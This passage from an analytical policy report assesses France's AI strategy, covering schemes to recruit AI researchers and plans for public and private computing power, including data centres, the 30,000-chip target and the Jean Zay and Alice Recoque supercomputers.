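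By 30 June 2025 the state had announced the scheme again but had not committed any of the €40 million or chosen an agency to run it. In February 2025 an interministerial committee made training and attracting talent a priority of the strategy's third phase, and Inria's *Choose France For Science/AI Faculty/AI'm in France* (2025) dates the programme to the Paris AI summit that month. On 5 May Macron launched Choose France for Science, which absorbed the chairs into a plan to recruit researchers from abroad in all fields.

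Inria and 15 universities opened their call for candidates in June 2025. They offered permanent posts with unspecified "attractive salaries" and a three-year package to pay for doctoral students, postdocs and engineers. The posts were open to researchers in cybersecurity and quantum computing as well as AI. Candidates could come from universities or companies and have any nationality, but they had to already hold a permanent position outside France.

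This last condition avoids a weakness of earlier chairs. In the strategy's first phase, ANR awarded 40 AI chairs under a programme to "attract and support talent", and four went to people who were already members of IRISA, a computer science laboratory in Rennes (IRISA, 2020). Such awards may keep good researchers but do not bring in new ones. However, the condition also excludes postdocs abroad (including French ones), for whom a salary of €80,000 would make the most difference. The AI programme is stricter about career stage than the wider plan, which the French Ministry of Higher Education, Research and Space (2026) opens to promising postdocs in any discipline.

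The general programme has had some success. Campus France's *Choose France for Science* reports that a jury chose 46 researchers from 119 applications in the first round, which the government presented in February 2026. Of the 46, 41 came from the United States and 13 were French citizens returning home. The €100 million budget covers all fields, and AI is only one of several in which the recruits work. The ministry's *Profile of the first 46 recipients* (2026) emphasises climate research, gives no separate number for AI and does not list Inria as a host institution. The first-round results therefore give little indication of whether anyone has filled the AI Faculty chairs.

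Other schemes were recruiting at the same time. The research programme PEPR IA has its own "attractivity" chairs, which LRI's *PEPR IA* describes as a way to bring foreign AI talent to France. A presentation by the mathematician Gabriel Peyre puts their budget at about €12 million. One of these chairs, advertised in ELLIS's *AI Research Chair for Emerging Talent (4-year position)* (2026), offers an early-career researcher up to €1 million over four years to build a team at Inria. The CNRS ran a call, AI Rising Talents, from February to April 2026 for projects involving at least two of its laboratories. In Toulouse, ANITI advertised chairs in trustworthy AI to junior and senior researchers through the Inria initiative.

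The €40 million for AI Faculty France and the €12 million for the PEPR chairs would together pay for about fifty people at €1 million each. That is about a sixth of the commission's lower target of 300, although the target also includes people companies would hire.

All these chairs help selected researchers but leave the rules unchanged for everyone else. The Cour lists six research and training schemes in the strategy's second phase, and none of them sets response times for administrations or creates separate pay rules for AI researchers. In November 2025 it was still advising the state to launch a mission on the "attractiveness of AI talent". The commission had used nearly the same name for its recruitment drive abroad, but the Cour's mission was meant to improve conditions for AI researchers in France. The Cour also wanted the state to work out how many permanent AI researchers and teachers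 the country needs, and to have universities plan their hiring accordingly. It would have had little reason to recommend the mission if the AI exception had been in force, so the state had probably not adopted the exception by then. The posts advertised in 2026 also suggest that the exception was not in force, since they offer money for research projects and, in some cases, a permanent job, but no relief from the ordinary rules.

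## Computing power for research and industry

Training a large AI model can occupy thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), for months. Running a finished model (inference) takes much less computing power for each answer, but the total grows with the number of users. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission wanted France to become "a major center of computing power" through both public supercomputers and private data centres. The supercomputers are free to laboratories and companies that contribute to open research, while the data centres rent out their computing power.

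Europe trailed the United States in both public and private computing power. In late 2023 it had 143 of the world's 500 largest supercomputers, close to the United States' 161, but only 24% of the 500 machines' combined power, compared with 53% for the United States. The gap was far wider among private companies. The commission estimated that Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon bought 400,000 GPUs in 2023, while European companies bought a few thousand.

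### Why in France?

The commission concedes that Europe does not need to train and run all of its AI within its borders, but it cites sensitive uses, resilience and the trade balance as reasons to have computing capacity there.

Sensitive uses are the best of the three. The armed forces already keep their own machines, and the commission expects tax offices, hospitals and courts to need secure computing too. But who runs a machine matters more here than where it is, since American law can require American companies to hand over data they store abroad. *Data centers en France* (Kloetzli, 2026), a critique of the sovereignty argument, cites a European Commission forecast that Amazon, Microsoft and Google will operate 65% of Europe's data centres by 2028.

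The commission discusses resilience by comparing computing to electricity, saying that France need not generate all of its own but that importing 80% would be dangerous. Locating computing in France does help resilience, because a foreign government can cut off a remote service more easily than it can seize a building near Paris. Taiwan follows this logic by requiring AI computing to be on the island while letting American companies provide nearly all of it. The argument supports some minimum capacity, but the commission does not say how much.

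France would still depend on foreign chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC has 85% of the market for manufacturing the most advanced chips. Recommendation 13, the most expensive in the plan at €7.7 billion, was meant to reduce this dependence. The commission sensibly advised focusing on chips for inference and for devices such as cars, where the market was more open, rather than competing with Nvidia's current products. France has a separate electronics strategy, but the third phase of its AI strategy includes only €25 million for chips and related software, about 0.3% of what the commission wanted.

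The trade argument is the weakest because a data centre in France adds to imports when it buys its chips, just as a French company does when it rents computing abroad. At roughly €30,000 each, a plausible price in 2024, 30,000 H100s would add €900 million to imports.

### The 30,000-chip target

The commission set a target of 30,000 "H100 equivalents", the H100 being Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time. It assumed that three groups of companies would each need 10,000 chips.

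| Type of company | Number | Chips for training, each | Chips for inference, each | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Trains foundation models | 5 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Refines existing models | 50 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Uses models in its operations | 1,000 | – | 10 | 10,000 |
| **Total** | | | | **30,000** |

The commission did not explain why France should have 5, 50 and 1,000 such companies. It wanted to be able to support them by 2026 but gave 2024 as the date for securing the chips. As a check, it noted that 30,000 chips was 3% of Nvidia's expected production for 2024, the same as France's share of world GDP. That would be a fair share by income, but French companies may need more or fewer.

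The electricity figures follow from the 700 watts that an H100 draws at full power:

30,000 × 700 W = 21 MW

21 MW × 8,760 hours × 60% use ≈ 110 GWh a year

The commission compares this to the consumption of 50,000 people, or 0.22% of French electricity exports in 2023. The arithmetic is right but covers only the chips. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at about 10 kW, or nearly 1.3 kW per chip, which would bring the total to about 38 MW, excluding cooling for the building.

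A more serious error is in the starting point. The commission assumed that training the three versions of Llama 2, a model that Meta released in July 2023, took the equivalent of 100 H100s for just over four months, or about 300,000 chip-hours. Meta's own figures, in *Llama 2* (2023), are for the A100, Nvidia's previous chip:

184,320 + 368,640 + 1,720,320 = 2,273,280 A100 hours

Both numbers can be right only if one H100 does the work of 7.6 A100s. Nvidia's rated speeds for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training put the ratio at about 3.2. At that ratio, training Llama 2 would have taken about 710,000 H100 hours, or nearly 240 chips for four months instead of 100. The commission scaled all its other estimates from this one, so correcting it would raise the target from 30,000 chips to about 70,000.

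The commission expected the next generation of models to need ten times as much computing power, or 1,000 chips each. Four months after the commission's report, Meta published *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which describes training the largest version on up to 16,000 H100 chips, more than half the number the commission wanted for all of France.

The commission called its figures short-term projections and left out the needs of digital giants, which it said could easily double the total. But it also wanted Europe to be able to train "the most advanced AI models", and the giants were already setting how much computing power those required. The target made more sense for smaller companies refining or using models.

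By 2026, much larger facilities were under discussion. The European Union is planning "gigafactories" with about 100,000 of the latest chips each. A campus planned at Fouju, south-east of Paris, would have up to 1.4 GW of power, 67 times the commission's 21 MW.

### Four ways to attract data centres

The commission budgeted €1 billion over five years for recommendation 14, barely more than the price of the chips. It therefore wanted the state to help private companies build most of the capacity.

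In the short term, the state would organise a group purchase of chips to help smaller French buyers when supplies were tight. It would also hold a tender for companies to build computing centres, and guarantee the centres a minimum level of use. If the guarantee covered 60% of a centre's capacity and customers rented only 40%, the state would pay for the missing 20%. Such a guarantee costs the state little when demand is strong, but investors have the least need for it then. The commission wanted the tender open to non-European suppliers and the winners to get help with setting up and connecting to the electricity grid.

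The fourth instrument was a tax credit for companies that rent computing power for research and development at a centre in France. The commission said openly that it aimed to attract data centres, not to subsidise computing in general. The requirement to use a French centre might not survive a legal challenge. In 2005 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case brought by Laboratoires Fournier, that France could not restrict its existing research tax credit to research carried out in France.

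The Cour des comptes does not list the group purchase, the guarantee or the tax credit among the computing measures of the strategy's second and third phases, so the state had probably adopted none of them by November 2025. It did act on sites and connections, and in February 2025 it identified 35 sites that it considered ready for data centres. The third phase's €70 million for computing came from the existing cloud strategy.

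### The €109 billion

Private investors promised far more than the commission had asked for. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Macron announced €109 billion of private investment over the following years, mainly for data centres. Among the largest projects is the Fouju campus, backed by the Emirati fund MGX, the French public investment bank Bpifrance, Nvidia and Mistral.

Chang (2026) reports in *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges* that the Choose France investment summit in mid-2026 produced further commitments for about 10 GW of capacity, including €75 billion for three data centres in the north. In November, at another Choose France event, Orange and the investment manager Morrison said they planned a €3 billion joint venture with 400 MW of capacity. The government presented €42.5 billion of projects across all sectors at that event. Only €14.9 billion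 of this was new, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Choose France* (2026), so adding up the totals from successive summits would count some money twice.

Much less is known about what investors have built, because the available figures mostly count pledges and reserved electricity, not how much of the €109 billion companies have spent. Data-centre projects had reserved 5 GW of grid power at the end of 2024, 14 GW in November 2025 and nearly 21 GW in October 2026, according to figures from the Shift Project, a French energy think tank, cited in Breizh-Info's *Centres de donnée Data centers* (2026). The latest figure is about a thousand times the commission's 21 MW, but it covers data centres of every kind, and many may never open. French companies hold only 9% of the reserved capacity, which again weakens the case that local data centres mean national control.

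The commission was right to worry about grid connections. Loupia's *Pourquoi faut-il jusqu'à neuf ans pour raccorder un data center* (2026) reports that operators in the most congested parts of the Paris region wait up to nine years for a connection, longer than it takes to get permits and build. Projects that may never go ahead can lengthen the queue. Local opposition is another obstacle. The Fouju campus faced six legal challenges from environmental groups at the end of November 2026, according to Le Fil IA's *L'Institut Paris Région prévient que la puissance des data centers franciliens pourrait* (2026), a summary of reporting by Le Monde.

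The commission's confidence about electricity now looks less justified. It thought that France could double or triple its target to serve neighbouring countries, because 110 GWh was tiny compared with the country's electricity exports. In its high scenario, the Shift Project's *Déploiement actuel et à venir des centres de données en France* (2026) estimates that data centres could use 80 TWh a year by 2035 if most projects with grid rights go ahead. That is over 700 times the commission's figure and more than France exported in 2023. The think tank warns that the surplus could disappear by then as transport, heating and industry switch to electricity, but it considers the risk of conflict between uses limited until 2035 unless renewable energy grows more slowly than planned.

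### Jean Zay and Alice Recoque

None of these private projects is primarily for academic research. French AI laboratories rely mainly on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer on the Saclay plateau near Paris. The state announced an extension of the machine in June 2023 and committed the money that December, so the extension did not result from the commission's 2024 report. It cost €45 million and more than tripled the machine's speed, from 37 to 126 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second). The state had paid out nearly all of its share by June 2025, which was quick by the standards of the strategy. Running costs put more strain on the research budget, because the CNRS alone pays the electricity bill of about €3.4 million a year.

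The Cour des comptes reports that demand for the enlarged Jean Zay supercomputer is more than five times what it can supply. Some of that excess may arise because access is free, which gives researchers little reason to ask for less. But Jean Zay is small by industrial standards. The commission equates 30,000 H100s with almost two exaflops, or 2,000 petaflops. By that measure, all of Jean Zay is equivalent to just under 2,000 H100s, about what the commission thought one company would need to train and run its models.

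The next public supercomputer, Alice Recoque, will be much bigger and should exceed one exaflop. It is named after a French computing pioneer. The commission knew it as "Jules Verne", which is now the name of only the consortium behind it. Its purchase, installation and maintenance cost €354.8 million, according to EuroHPC JU's *Contract Signed for Alice Recoque, Europe's New Exascale Supercomputer* (2025). EuroHPC, the joint European supercomputing programme, pays half, and France, the Netherlands and Greece pay the rest. The CEA, the French atomic energy research body that will host the machine, puts the full cost at €554 million over five years of operation.

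The Alice Recoque supercomputer project also predates the commission. *Alice Recoque and AI Factory France beyond Exascale* (Requena, 2025) dates the choice of a French host to June 2023. The commission wanted the state to speed up work on such machines and expected this one in 2026, but EuroHPC signed the contract only in November 2025. *Alice Recoque* (2026), published by GENCI, the public company that provides French researchers with supercomputing, gives the date as the end of 2027.

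Alice Recoque will partly reduce the dependence on Nvidia. It will have some processors from the European company SiPearl, but its main AI chips will come from AMD, another American company. Researchers who wrote their programs for Nvidia's software will have to adapt them, and GENCI is setting up a team of 12 to help.

### What researchers will get

The Cour des comptes expects France's public computing capacity to reach 1.2 exaflops, six times the present level. French researchers will not get six times as much computing, however. EuroHPC and the consortium will divide Alice Recoque's time in proportion to what they paid, so half goes to EuroHPC, and the Dutch and Greek partners have a claim on the rest. If today's capacity is 0.2 exaflops and France controls at most half of the new exaflop, the time under French control will rise to

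0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 exaflops

or at most three and a half times the present amount. French teams can also apply for EuroHPC's half, but in competition with the rest of Europe.

AI laboratories will have to share Alice Recoque with other users, including climate scientists and fusion researchers, who are preparing programs for it. The machine is also open to industry and public bodies. EuroHPC JU announced no guaranteed share for academics. Even if AI research received its full part of the added capacity, this might not meet demand, which is already more than five times supply on Jean Zay and will probably have grown by the end of 2027.

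The wider European programmes are aimed more at companies. EuroHPC is overseeing 19 "AI factories", which combine supercomputers with free support for start-ups and small firms. AI Factory France, chosen in March 2025, will be built around the Alice Recoque supercomputer. In February 2025, the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories, which are to be about four times as powerful as the AI factories.

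The Cour thinks that the state can no longer pay for most of the infrastructure, and it is surely right about machines of this size. Until now, France has mainly opened public computers to private users. The Cour wants it to plan for public laboratories and smaller companies to use private computers that taxpayers have helped to fund. It recommends new public-private partnerships to finance, build and run these machines, with open access for all users. It does not say how much computing time the owners should set aside or what they should charge for it.

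An existing partnership between GENCI, the CNRS and the French cloud company Scaleway instead gives companies a convenient route from public to private computing. Requena reports that one of the partnership's first users, a start-up working on breast cancer, does its research on GENCI's machines and serves its customers from Scaleway's. The partnership does not give university laboratories more computing power of either kind.

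The state's best chance to obtain computing time for researchers is before a data centre opens, while the owner still needs a site, a grid connection or public capital. At Fouju, the state is an investor through Bpifrance. The commission proposed that large investors in computing give 1% of their capacity to developing countries, which would be a suitable model for French laboratories, but it did not suggest anything similar for them. One per cent of a 1.4 GW campus would be 14 MW, about five times the average power that Jean Zay uses.
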